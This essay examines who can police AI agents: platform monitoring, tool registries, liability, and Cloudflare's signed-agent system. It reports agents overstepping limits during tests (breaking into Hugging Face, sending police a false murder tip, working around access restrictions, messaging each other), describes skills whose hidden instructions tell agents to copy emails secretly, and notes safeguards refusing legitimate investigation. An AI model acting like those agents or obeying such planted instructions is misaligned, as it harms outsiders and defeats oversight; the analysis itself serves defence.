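A platform can process data without anyone at the company knowing about it. Some customers use services that keep no logs. Others might have contracts that allow software to scan their data but forbid the platform's staff to read it, or might keep the logs in their own storage. In those cases the platform could still block an agent's payment as it happened, but might be unable to find out a month later why the agent had tried to make it.

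How much a platform can see also depends on where the tools run. If a customer of Claude Managed Agents keeps code execution on its own machines, Anthropic can see the command and the result but not necessarily everything the program did in between. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write code might bypass the component that checks its tool calls, which they regard as an open problem.

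Splitting a job across platforms can hide a sequence of actions even if nobody intends it to. If one platform runs the agent that reads medical certificates and another runs the agent that sends emails, the first sees only an authorised reading and the second only an ordinary email. The bottling company could combine the two records, but neither platform could do so alone. Even the company might be too late to prevent a violation. Kaptein et al. note that when an outside service provides only logs, its customer can only detect violations afterwards.

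Tool registries see far less. One download of a parts-search tool might supply a thousand agents or none, and the official MCP Registry does not host the downloads. A registry is better placed to watch publishers. If one account lists fifty tools with nearly identical names overnight, the registry can notice before any agent uses them.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed first, even though OpenAI controlled the models, the agents and the environment meant to contain them. OpenAI had a fuller view of these agents than most platforms have of their customers' agents.

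Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts real security threats from background noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company's staff then used AI to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of days. They could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used.

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. According to its later technical report, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down, made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were on the internet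 again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a further alert about activity inside OpenAI led staff to login details for Hugging Face. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. In its statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That description is generous to OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already stopped the part of the activity on its own systems and disclosed it publicly.

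OpenAI had much of the information it needed, but its staff didn't connect it in time. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know in early July that agents were leaving messages for each other, or how much that mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

This may understate what a platform could do in normal use, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later ran the review system from its commercial products on records from the incident and reports that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the test was OpenAI's own and would be more convincing if it included the number of false alarms.

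Hugging Face's investigation shows why false alarms matter. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers could see the full text of the requests, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, and blocked them. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

A duty on third-party platforms would not have applied to this breach. OpenAI was running its own agents in its own research environment, and the software service the agents took over was a copy OpenAI hosted itself. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services, but each company could see only what happened on its own systems. To cover the incident, a rule would have to apply to anyone who runs agents, including model developers during internal tests.

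### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, less than a week after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned several things, including logging in and making purchases, but did not rule out submitting forms. One of the pages had a form for tips, so the model filled it in and wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

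Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, but nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

This case supports the claim that the company running an agent knows things that nobody else does. The police website received a plausible message that appeared to come from an anonymous member of the public. Anyone who could also see the agent's instructions would have known that the witness was software and had never been near the scene. But nobody at Anthropic stopped the message, and the website prevented it from reaching the police without knowing either fact about the witness.

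A platform's gateway could have blocked the tip if somebody had written a rule against submitting forms to the police. But such a rule is easy to overlook. The instructions listed several kinds of risky action, and the model took one that wasn't on the list.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed on 9 October. In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that was supposed to require a token or payment, or got around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each agency.

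Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviour was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. A workaround is easier to recognise when the steps before it are visible. A website may receive only a successful request, while whoever runs the agent can see that it came straight after a refusal.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Third-party platforms could run a similar check for their customers, but a law requiring them to do so would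 not have covered the October cases, which all came from Anthropic's own testing and internal use.

Neither company's experience shows how often third-party platforms miss harm. A platform that never noticed a problem would have nothing to disclose.

### The privacy cost of wider monitoring

Thorough monitoring requires a lot of reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of the models' work. The search missed a fourth, from January, which staff discovered in August after gathering more transcripts to share with the evaluator METR.

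Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

These were records of Anthropic's own work. On a commercial platform, the 9.2 million flagged records would belong to customers, and nearly all would show no wrongdoing. They might contain a company's prices, a job application or the forklift driver's medical certificate. The driver never chose the platform and may not know it exists. A platform that kept such records for thousands of businesses would also be an attractive target for thieves.

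Some checks need much less data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that most of their rules could work from a few running records, such as the highest sensitivity rating so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has given approval. The platform would record that the office agent had read something rated 8 for sensitivity, but it wouldn't need to keep a copy of the certificate.

Platforms can also leave the contents out of their logs. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that checks each action against a set of rules before it happens. In early measurements on one machine, the check took less than a hundredth of a second. The log records which rule applied and a label for each detail involved, but not the detail itself. For the email to the temp agency, it might show that the agent had sent a "medical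 reason" without naming the illness.

The drawback is that investigators learn less. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a decision in full would require more detailed records. A log showing that 3,000 invoices each had an amount and a description would do little to prove that they were fake.

Platforms could instead keep full records but open them only after an incident and with independent approval. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, the company's investigators found the address of an OpenAI system and an account that the agents had used on another service. A victim with clues like these could ask a platform whether any of its agents had used that account at the time of the breach. The platform could answer by searching for the account name, without anyone reading other customers' records.

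The records would have to last long enough to be useful. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost the evidence of the January incident long before August. The same limit would have kept the record of the false police tip until nine days after Anthropic reported it.

*Beyond Task Success* offers a sensible test for choosing between live checks and later audits. A live check is suitable if software can detect the action in time to stop it and the rule is clear enough to apply automatically. A €200 spending limit meets both conditions, but a ban on fake invoices doesn't, because an invoice doesn't show whether anyone did the work. Records that investigators can open later are more useful for enforcing that ban.

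But locked records help only if somebody notices the harm and asks for them. Hugging Face noticed within days. The forklift driver might never find out what the agent told the temp agency, and so would have no reason to ask for the log. For leaks like that, a live check limited to a few kinds of sensitive data would protect people better than a complete archive, and would collect less data about everyone else.

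## How well do tool registries keep harmful tools out?

Tool registry operators can inspect a tool before anyone installs it. If inspection works, it protects everyone who gets tools from the registry, including people with self-hosted agents. Most of the evidence on whether inspection works concerns skills.

### ClawHub before and after scanning

In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the registry for the self-hosted agent OpenClaw. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 harmful skills that researchers found on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that they couldn't keep up with the volume of submissions.

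The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 percent. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of them belonged to one campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube utilities. Their professional-looking documentation told users to first install another program, which stole passwords. Because that program was stored elsewhere, the skills' own files could look harmless.

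OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by adding a way for users to report skills. By default, ClawHub hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. This relies on victims noticing something wrong, but a well-made password stealer shows no visible signs. Reports from four accounts could also hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

ClawHub then began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines and uses an AI model to summarise what a skill does. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal finds benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. When OpenClaw announced the scanning, it called it "not a silver bullet" because it can miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language. ClawHub also added its own review system, ClawScan.

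Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, after these changes, and found five harmful skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two delivered password stealers to Macs using the same fake-prerequisite trick as the first campaign, and ClawHub had given one of those skills a "Pass". A third carried malware from the first campaign. The security company JFrog had publicly described that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

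The other two skills were financial schemes with no malware. One offered financial advice, but always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time from an outside server. The second got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help it screen skills.

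Scanning probably stopped many crude attacks, since Unit 42 reported five cases, far fewer than Koi's 341. But Unit 42 did not report a rate, and other counts are hard to compare. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills at about the same time as Koi's audit, but they did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, reports a November count by the company Acronis. None of these totals shows whether a new skill on ClawHub is safer now than in February.

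### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from about one in four to one in 600, mostly because researchers measure different things. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, while a malicious skill is meant to cause it. The bottling company's parts-search skill would be vulnerable if it kept a password in an unprotected file, and malicious if it sent the password to a thief.

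Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the high estimate in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates and unusable entries. Their software checked for 14 patterns, such as hidden instructions, code that sends data to outside addresses, and requests for more access than a skill needs. It found at least one pattern in 26.1 percent of the analysed skills.

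In a test on hand-labelled skills, 86.7 percent of the skills the software flagged were vulnerable, and it caught 82.5 percent of the vulnerable skills. The false alarms and missed skills nearly cancel out. If the test skills were typical, the true share of vulnerable skills would be about 27 percent.

However, the researchers use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless coding and merely risky patterns, and they say their software can't reliably tell these apart. Among skills they sorted by purpose, security-testing tools had the highest rate of vulnerabilities, 67.4 percent, partly because such tools have to imitate attacks. They also found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2 percent of all the skills.

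Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, checked how often such suspicions are right. The team, which included some of the same researchers, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. Software flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the team ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys to see whether it would try to steal them. Two researchers examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16 percent of the collection. That is about a thirtieth of the share the earlier study had suspected of being malicious.

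The true number is higher than 157, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and some attacks wait longer. The researchers reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills that the test had not confirmed and judged 1.9 percent to be attacks it had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 more. Another 93.2 percent contained triggers that never went off during the test, so the number of missed attacks could be much higher.

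A single actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1 percent. Each imitated a different brand, but all 85 shared 26 identical lines of text, so registries could have caught the whole group with a simple check for near-identical listings.

Other malicious skills are harder to find because the harm is in the written instructions. The instructions contained 84.2 percent of the problems the team recorded in the 157 skills. One email skill told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address and not to tell the user. A person who read the file would probably refuse to install the skill, but an agent might follow the instructions.

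There is less evidence on MCP servers. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early research that found weaknesses in 7.2 percent of servers and "tool poisoning" in 5.5 percent. Tool poisoning means hiding harmful instructions in a tool's description.

### How far scanners disagree

By the end of May, ClawHub had more than 67,000 skills, over 20 times as many as when Koi audited it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 of them. The first, VirusTotal, looks mainly for known malware. The second searches code and text for risky patterns. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, assesses what a skill's instructions and permissions would let an agent do. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were partly studying their own products.

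At least one of the three scanners flagged 52.8 percent of the skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9 percent had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 0.69 percent of all the skills.

Part of the disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills, while the other two scanners flag about 8 and 7 percent. SkillSpector accounts for about nine in ten of the flags that only one scanner raised. But the other two scanners' flags rarely overlap either, with only 586 of the 9,073 skills they flagged between them flagged by both.

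Two scanners can disagree and both be right, since a skill may be free of malware and still give an agent too much power. ClawHub uses an AI model to weigh the evidence on each skill, and the model judged 61.9 percent of skills clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent (206 skills) malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8 percent of the malicious group and SkillSpector only 6.8 percent. In the suspicious group, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7 percent and SkillSpector 75.3 percent. The study doesn't compare the model's verdicts with human judgement, so it can't show which scanner is right when they disagree.

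Comparisons between marketplaces are even less reliable. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8 percent of skills on ClawHub, 23 percent on Skills.sh and 6 percent on SkillsDirectory. The marketplaces use different scanners, so these figures don't show that ClawHub is eight times as dangerous as SkillsDirectory. On ClawHub alone, OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.9 percent of the skills it checked, while Cisco's flagged 16.7 percent. On Skills.sh, five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

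Holzbauer and colleagues then looked at the software projects behind 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming by itself, but much less so if it belongs to a well-documented password manager. Only 15 of the 2,887, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious.

This suggests that most flags are false alarms, though 0.52 percent is probably too low. An AI model made the assessments from short extracts, and people checked only 18 of the projects, judging them all benign. Attackers can also hide malware inside genuine projects. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen access token to put malware into 20 real developers' repositories.

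### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good scanner produces mostly false alarms when few skills are malicious. Suppose that the 157 confirmed cases were the only malicious skills among the 98,380, and that a scanner catches 95 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. It would flag about 149 malicious skills and 4,911 harmless ones, so only about 3 percent of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

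A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need more than 840 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Blocking every flagged skill without review would save that time but remove 33 harmless skills for each malicious one. For half of the flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 660 harmless skills.

The same scanner would have looked reliable on ClawHub in early February, when 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. It would have flagged 324 of those and 126 harmless skills, so 72 percent of its flags would have been right. A registry that adopted a scanner during an outbreak could therefore find a year later that nearly all its flags were false, even though the scanner worked as well as before.

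Acting only when two scanners agree would reduce false alarms but could let many malicious skills through. If two scanners of this quality made their mistakes independently, they would both flag about 142 of the 157 malicious skills and only 246 harmless ones, so 37 percent of their joint flags would be right. But real scanners are not equally good at finding the same things. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, so a rule that required it to agree with VirusTotal would have let at least 192 through.

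Checking in stages works better. Liu, Chen and colleagues used a lightweight scan to choose which skills to run in isolation, and people examined only the 762 that then behaved suspiciously. About one in five of those was malicious. Processing the whole collection took around 72 hours on one large server, which a registry could manage, though this method would still miss attacks that stayed dormant during the test.

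ClawHub avoids some of the harm from false alarms by warning about suspicious skills and blocking only those it judges malicious. But 37.8 percent of skills fall in the suspicious group, so many users would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

### Comparing two publication rules

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,947 listings from the skillsmp marketplace with 2,362 from ClawHub in October. It reports that skillsmp scans a skill when somebody installs it, while ClawHub has no documented requirement to review a skill before publication. It found signs of malicious intent in 6.6 percent of the skillsmp listings and 3.6 percent of the ClawHub ones, so the marketplace with the apparently stricter rule had the higher rate.

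This is weak evidence about the rules themselves. The researchers chose the two samples differently, and ClawHub's rate had been 6.3 percent before they added another 1,500 listings. They also used their own company's scanner, which no outsider had evaluated and which gave the same verdict on only 84 percent of repeat scans.

The difference between the rules may also be smaller than it appears. OpenClaw says it scans and moderates public listings, and Koc and colleagues describe a check before a skill enters ClawHub's catalogue. Pandey and colleagues claim only that they see no effect of the publication rules in their rates. A better test would compare one marketplace before and after it changed its rule.

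### Removal, re-uploading and later changes

Registries usually remove a malicious skill once somebody gives them good evidence. The marketplaces had removed 147 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills by the time Liu, Chen and colleagues submitted their paper, and later removed the rest. But malicious skills had gone undetected for up to three months. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their report in February, 8 of the 76 malicious skills they had confirmed were still on ClawHub.

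Attackers can also easily upload a skill again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw them republish the same malicious skill under new names and accounts, and one attacker used software to create more than 40 similar skills. A rule that accounts must be a week old does little to stop someone who opens twenty accounts in advance. ClawHub's usage policy now bans bulk publishing, which should at least make the crudest attempts easier to stop.

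Copies can survive outside the registry. The campaign that used the stolen token had been spreading fake versions of popular coding skills since July. By late November the attacker's original account was gone, but the security company AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. One of the fake skills was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans, as Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*. A clean scan can be weak evidence that a skill is safe. In June, AIR had released a harmless test skill that passed every scanner AIR tried and, by the company's own account, reached about 26,000 agents, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

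Some skills become malicious only after people trust them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. ClawHub's daily scans could catch a change to a skill's files, but not necessarily a change on an outside server the skill consults, such as the one behind the financial advice. Pandey and colleagues found that 99 percent of listings that relied on other software left at least one version unspecified, so the software a user gets can change without any edit to the listing.

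Where a registry stores its files also affects how easily an attacker can replace them. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven repositories whose names an attacker could take over. An attacker who did so could replace the skills without changing the listings. ClawHub is less exposed to this attack because it distributes the files itself.

### Harmless tools and harmful uses

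Even if a registry caught every malicious skill, it would not stop the invoice fraudster. He needs one skill to fill in an invoice template and another to send email. Both would pass a malware scan, and should, because honest businesses use them every day. Vetting also would not stop the purchasing agent from ordering forty pump seals with a tool that works as its publisher intended.

Pandey and colleagues measured a skill's malicious intent separately from its exposure, which is how much damage its abilities could make possible. Of the 1,621 listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 were judged benign. Most of these are probably not malicious, since reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threats. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that uses a person's existing login to copy their meeting notes to their computer. ClawHub reasonably judged it clean,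 and SkillSpector reasonably gave it a risk score of 100.

A registry could tell users more about what a skill can do. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but the list only removes requests for confirmation and doesn't limit what the skill can reach. Of 6,061 readable listings, 770 included such a list, and 59 percent of those left out something the skill could do. Pandey and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplaces or independent assessors work out each skill's abilities from its files.

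The bottling company's programmer would find that useful, because she might look for another parts-search skill if she learned that the first could both read passwords and send data over the internet, as 397 of the listings could. The fraudster would learn only that his email skill can send email, which is what he wants it to do.

Registries can refuse tools whose harmful purpose is obvious. ClawHub classified as malicious a browser skill that openly promoted getting around websites' bot checks, even though the skill need not harm the person who installs it. But many tools have both good and bad uses. About a third of the listings in which Pandey and colleagues found any sign of a threat were tools for attacking computer systems, which companies also use to test their own defences. Banning these tools would inconvenience the testers, and a skilled attacker could still write a replacement.

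## Would platforms police agents well, and would it give them too much power?

A company that can stop harmful agents may not bother, or it may stop harmless ones that compete with it. Which is more likely depends a good deal on who pays the company. Businesses that run agents pay the agent platforms, so a platform usually loses money when it turns an agent away. Websites pay the companies that shield them from unwanted traffic, so those companies have more reason to keep agents out.

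### What platforms gain and lose by policing

The bottling company wouldn't let software spend its money without a way to set limits and check the results. To win customers like it, platforms offer spending rules, logs and inventories such as Microsoft's Agent 365. But these products protect customers from their own agents without protecting outsiders from those agents.

Platforms can also sell oversight. Cloudflare runs a network between many websites and their visitors that speeds up the sites and filters out attacks. It offers customers of its Enterprise bot-management product a searchable directory of bots and agents (*More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights*, 2026). According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, customers on every plan, including the free one, can block AI agents as a group. So a small shop can easily block all agents,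 but most of the tools for singling out particular ones come with the expensive Enterprise product.

Fear of lawsuits could motivate platforms to protect strangers, but only weakly while platforms have so few legal duties.

Platforms have stronger motives not to police agents. A platform that charges by usage earns as much from 3,000 fake invoices as from 3,000 real ones. Microsoft and Salesforce tell investors and customers how many agents they have registered or how many tasks those agents have done, and closing accounts lowers both numbers.

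Review also takes a lot of work. Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators* that yearly bot submissions to Cloudflare's directory have grown about sevenfold since 2023. Staff used to check every submission. Software now checks whether a bot is a duplicate, whether its name is specific enough, and whether its claimed method of proving its identity works. It passes unclear cases to staff. These are the checks that Kraakman's bouncer would make. The invoice fraudster could pass all of them with a properly identified agent, because none of them looks at what the agent sends.

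A platform that voluntarily adds stricter checks may lose new customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. This is a decent argument for a legal duty, since a rule covering all twelve large platforms would stop them from losing customers to each other over these checks. They could still lose customers who decide to host their own agents.

### Why a platform may prefer not to look

If a law makes a service liable only for wrongdoing it knows about, as the EU's rule for hosts does, a platform that looks for wrongdoing can expose itself to liability.

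Suppose a platform hosts 40 fraudsters, each of whom will do €10,000 of damage. If it doesn't monitor its customers, it knows about none of the fraudsters and owes nothing. If it does, its software flags all 40, along with many honest businesses. Staff review the flags, close 30 of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly clear the other 10. This prevents €300,000 of damage, but the victims of the remaining 10 can use the flags as evidence that the platform knew, and it may owe them €100,000. A lawyer could sensibly advise the platform to switch the monitoring off.

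A protection for good-faith monitoring would change that advice. The EU's Digital Services Act provides one for the services it covers, so a host does not lose its liability exemption solely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with care. But the Act doesn't settle whether an automated flag that nobody has read counts as knowledge.

A rule written for agent platforms could settle this. It might count a flag as knowledge only after staff have had a fixed time to review it, perhaps two days, and not count an honest mistake in the review as knowledge either. The platform in the example would then owe nothing for the 10 fraudsters it missed, unless it had ignored its own findings. The drawback is that the victims of those 10 would have to recover their money elsewhere.

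This kind of protection removes one reason for platforms to avoid monitoring, but monitoring would still cost them money and bring in none. A platform that cares only about profit would also need a duty to make reasonable checks.

### Why refusing is the safe choice

Liability leads to over-blocking if a platform pays for harm it misses but not for customers it wrongly turns away. In the earlier example, a platform refused 100 new customers to avoid paying for the damage two fraudsters among them would do, and the 98 honest customers missed out on €8,820 of value.

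If the platform had to compensate the honest customers, refusing everyone would cost it that €8,820, while accepting everyone would cost it €1,000 after fees. Paying €12 to check each customer, which wasn't worthwhile before, would now be its best choice, because it would lose only €220.

Compensation would be hard to administer. Customers would have to show that they were honest, and some fraudsters would file claims too. A modest fixed payment for wrongly closing an established account would be easier, though it wouldn't help new customers the platform turned away.

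Platforms also have options short of closing an account, such as holding a suspicious batch of invoices for a day or asking the sender for proof of identity. A law that gave platforms credit for these steps would do less damage than one based only on whether the fraudster's account was still open.

### How Cloudflare's signed agents work

Cloudflare already decides which agents count as trustworthy for a large part of the web, so its system is a useful test of how a private company uses that power.

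Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by their internet address or the name they give, but addresses change and anyone can give a false name. In May 2025 Cloudflare announced an alternative called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret, and posts the public key at a web address. When the agent visits a website, the company's system signs parts of the request with the private key. The website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key and uses it to check that the signature could only have been made by someone with the private key.

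Proof that a sender holds a particular key does not show that the sender is honest. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) calls such keys a pseudonymous form of identity.

Cloudflare introduced a category for "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that an agent qualifies if end users generally direct it, the infrastructure it runs on signs its requests, and it follows Cloudflare's policy. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Goose is open-source software that the company Block designed to run on a user's own computer, so signing isn't only for hosted agents.

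Amazon's AgentCore uses the system for its web browser. In October 2025 one key covered the whole service, but Amazon planned to give each customer its own. With a shared key, a website that blocked the invoice fraudster would also block the bottling company.

A company that wants its agent listed fills in a form, and Cloudflare decides whether to list it. Since July 2026, signed agents have been part of a wider "Verified" category. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires bots to identify themselves honestly and not behave abusively. Non-abusive behaviour includes keeping to a reasonable rate of requests and following a site's instructions to bots. Cloudflare can remove a service if, for example, it leaves security flaws unpatched or its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose.

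Website owners can overrule Cloudflare, but Cloudflare sets the defaults. It blocks unverified bots by default, and Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 new sites would also block AI agents by default on pages with advertisements. Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reports that the change took effect that day. It applies to Verified agents too. Cloudflare reasons that an owner who puts advertisements on a page wants a person to see it. That may be a reasonable commercial judgement, but it is unrelated to whether an agent is safe.

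### One gatekeeper or many lists?

Critics soon objected that Cloudflare was making itself the gatekeeper for agents. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* quotes the programmer Jordi Montes, who compared the system to a border checkpoint and wrote that "we need protocols, not gatekeepers". Montes has a business that handles payments for agents, so he would benefit from easier access, but his objection could still be valid. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, raised similar concerns.

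Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, thinks that signing requests is the right approach but that the approved list gives Cloudflare a commercial advantage. Careful vetting makes a "verified" label more reliable and also turns it into "a signal you can sell". Cloudflare also competes with some of the companies it vets, and its own remote browser was in the signed-agent category from the first day.

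Ingram also recalls that Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, even though Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called this a "dangerous" decision for an infrastructure company to make. Few people missed the forum, but the worry is that Cloudflare could also cut off someone more sympathetic, who would have nowhere to complain.

Cloudflare's answer is to let anyone publish a list. In October 2025 it proposed a registry format, a text file of web addresses where agents' public keys are stored. (Unlike a tool registry, it lists no tools, and it isn't quite an agent register because a key may not lead to an accountable person.) Each agent can also have a card with its operator's name, a contact and a purpose. For instance, a university could publish a list of research agents, and a website could import it along with lists from Cloudflare and several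 others.

Allowing rival lists addresses the fear that one company will own the only list, but not the power of the list that websites use by default. Lee and Becker say that more than 20 percent of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, and that losing trusted status there is "a deterrent with teeth". They are right, and this is the best argument for concentration. An agent that Cloudflare delists loses easy access to about a fifth of the web, rather than to a single shop. But a wrongful delisting does just as much damage, and a rival list helps only with websites that choose to import it.

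Lee and Becker also accept that their system of trust may extend only to "users who can afford to be identifiable", which could exclude people with good reasons for privacy as well as fraudsters.

### The case for agents controlled by users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) worry less about who checks agents than about who controls them. They use "platforms" to mean companies that stand between people and what they look for, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, along with AI companies that hope to join them. A "platform agent" is one that such a company controls and runs in its own interest. An "agent advocate" acts only for its user, ideally running on the user's machine or in an encrypted private cloud.

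They expect platform agents to win by default, because the big companies already have the users, the data and a need to earn back what they have spent on AI. These agents could worsen existing problems. Advertising today has a small effect on each person, but an agent that had handled someone's shopping and email for years could influence that person much more precisely. People who no longer compare products themselves might not notice if the agent favoured its own company's products. Switching to another agent would also mean giving up one that knew them well.

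Stocker and Lehr (2025) call the hidden beneficiaries "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. For example, an advertiser might pay an AI company to recommend its pump seals, and the bottling company would think its agent had found the best offer.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn that platform companies could build their own rules into agents and stop conduct they dislike before it happens. This matters for safety duties because a gateway that can block fake invoices can just as easily block orders to a competitor, and the bottling company might see only an error message.

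They propose public access to computing power and capable AI models, open standards, and competition rules that stop large platforms from blocking users' agents. Agents would carry credentials that trace their actions to an accountable person or company. Clearinghouses, similar to the systems behind online card payments, would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that a decentralised system would be riskier, because central control makes it easier to govern users, and that agent advocates might embolden malicious people. But they say that, with suitable safeguards, their proposal would be a "pareto improvement", one that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. That seems too strong, because the invoice fraudster's victims would be worse off if he got a capable agent that no company could switch off. The clearinghouses could also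 become chokepoints. Kapoor and colleagues think they wouldn't, because each would do only one job, but card networks also do a fairly narrow job and have still put a lot of pressure on sellers.

### Why large platforms resist outside agents

Large consumer platforms have a strong reason to keep agent advocates out. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* that agents threaten the attention these platforms sell to advertisers. Google earned $264 billion from advertising in 2024, and advertisers pay because people look at its pages. An agent that fetches an answer or buys a product skips the advertisements. The agent's developer also gets the data about what the user wanted, and perhaps a chance to sell product placement.

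A platform can respond by offering its own agent, but Amazon's shopping agent, for example, can't book a flight and a hotel. A platform can also charge for access to its programming interfaces, but an agent can avoid the fee by using the ordinary website as a person would. Lin and colleagues therefore predict that some platforms will consider sabotage, such as adding page elements that people ignore but that confuse an agent into clicking repeatedly without making progress. They don't endorse this.

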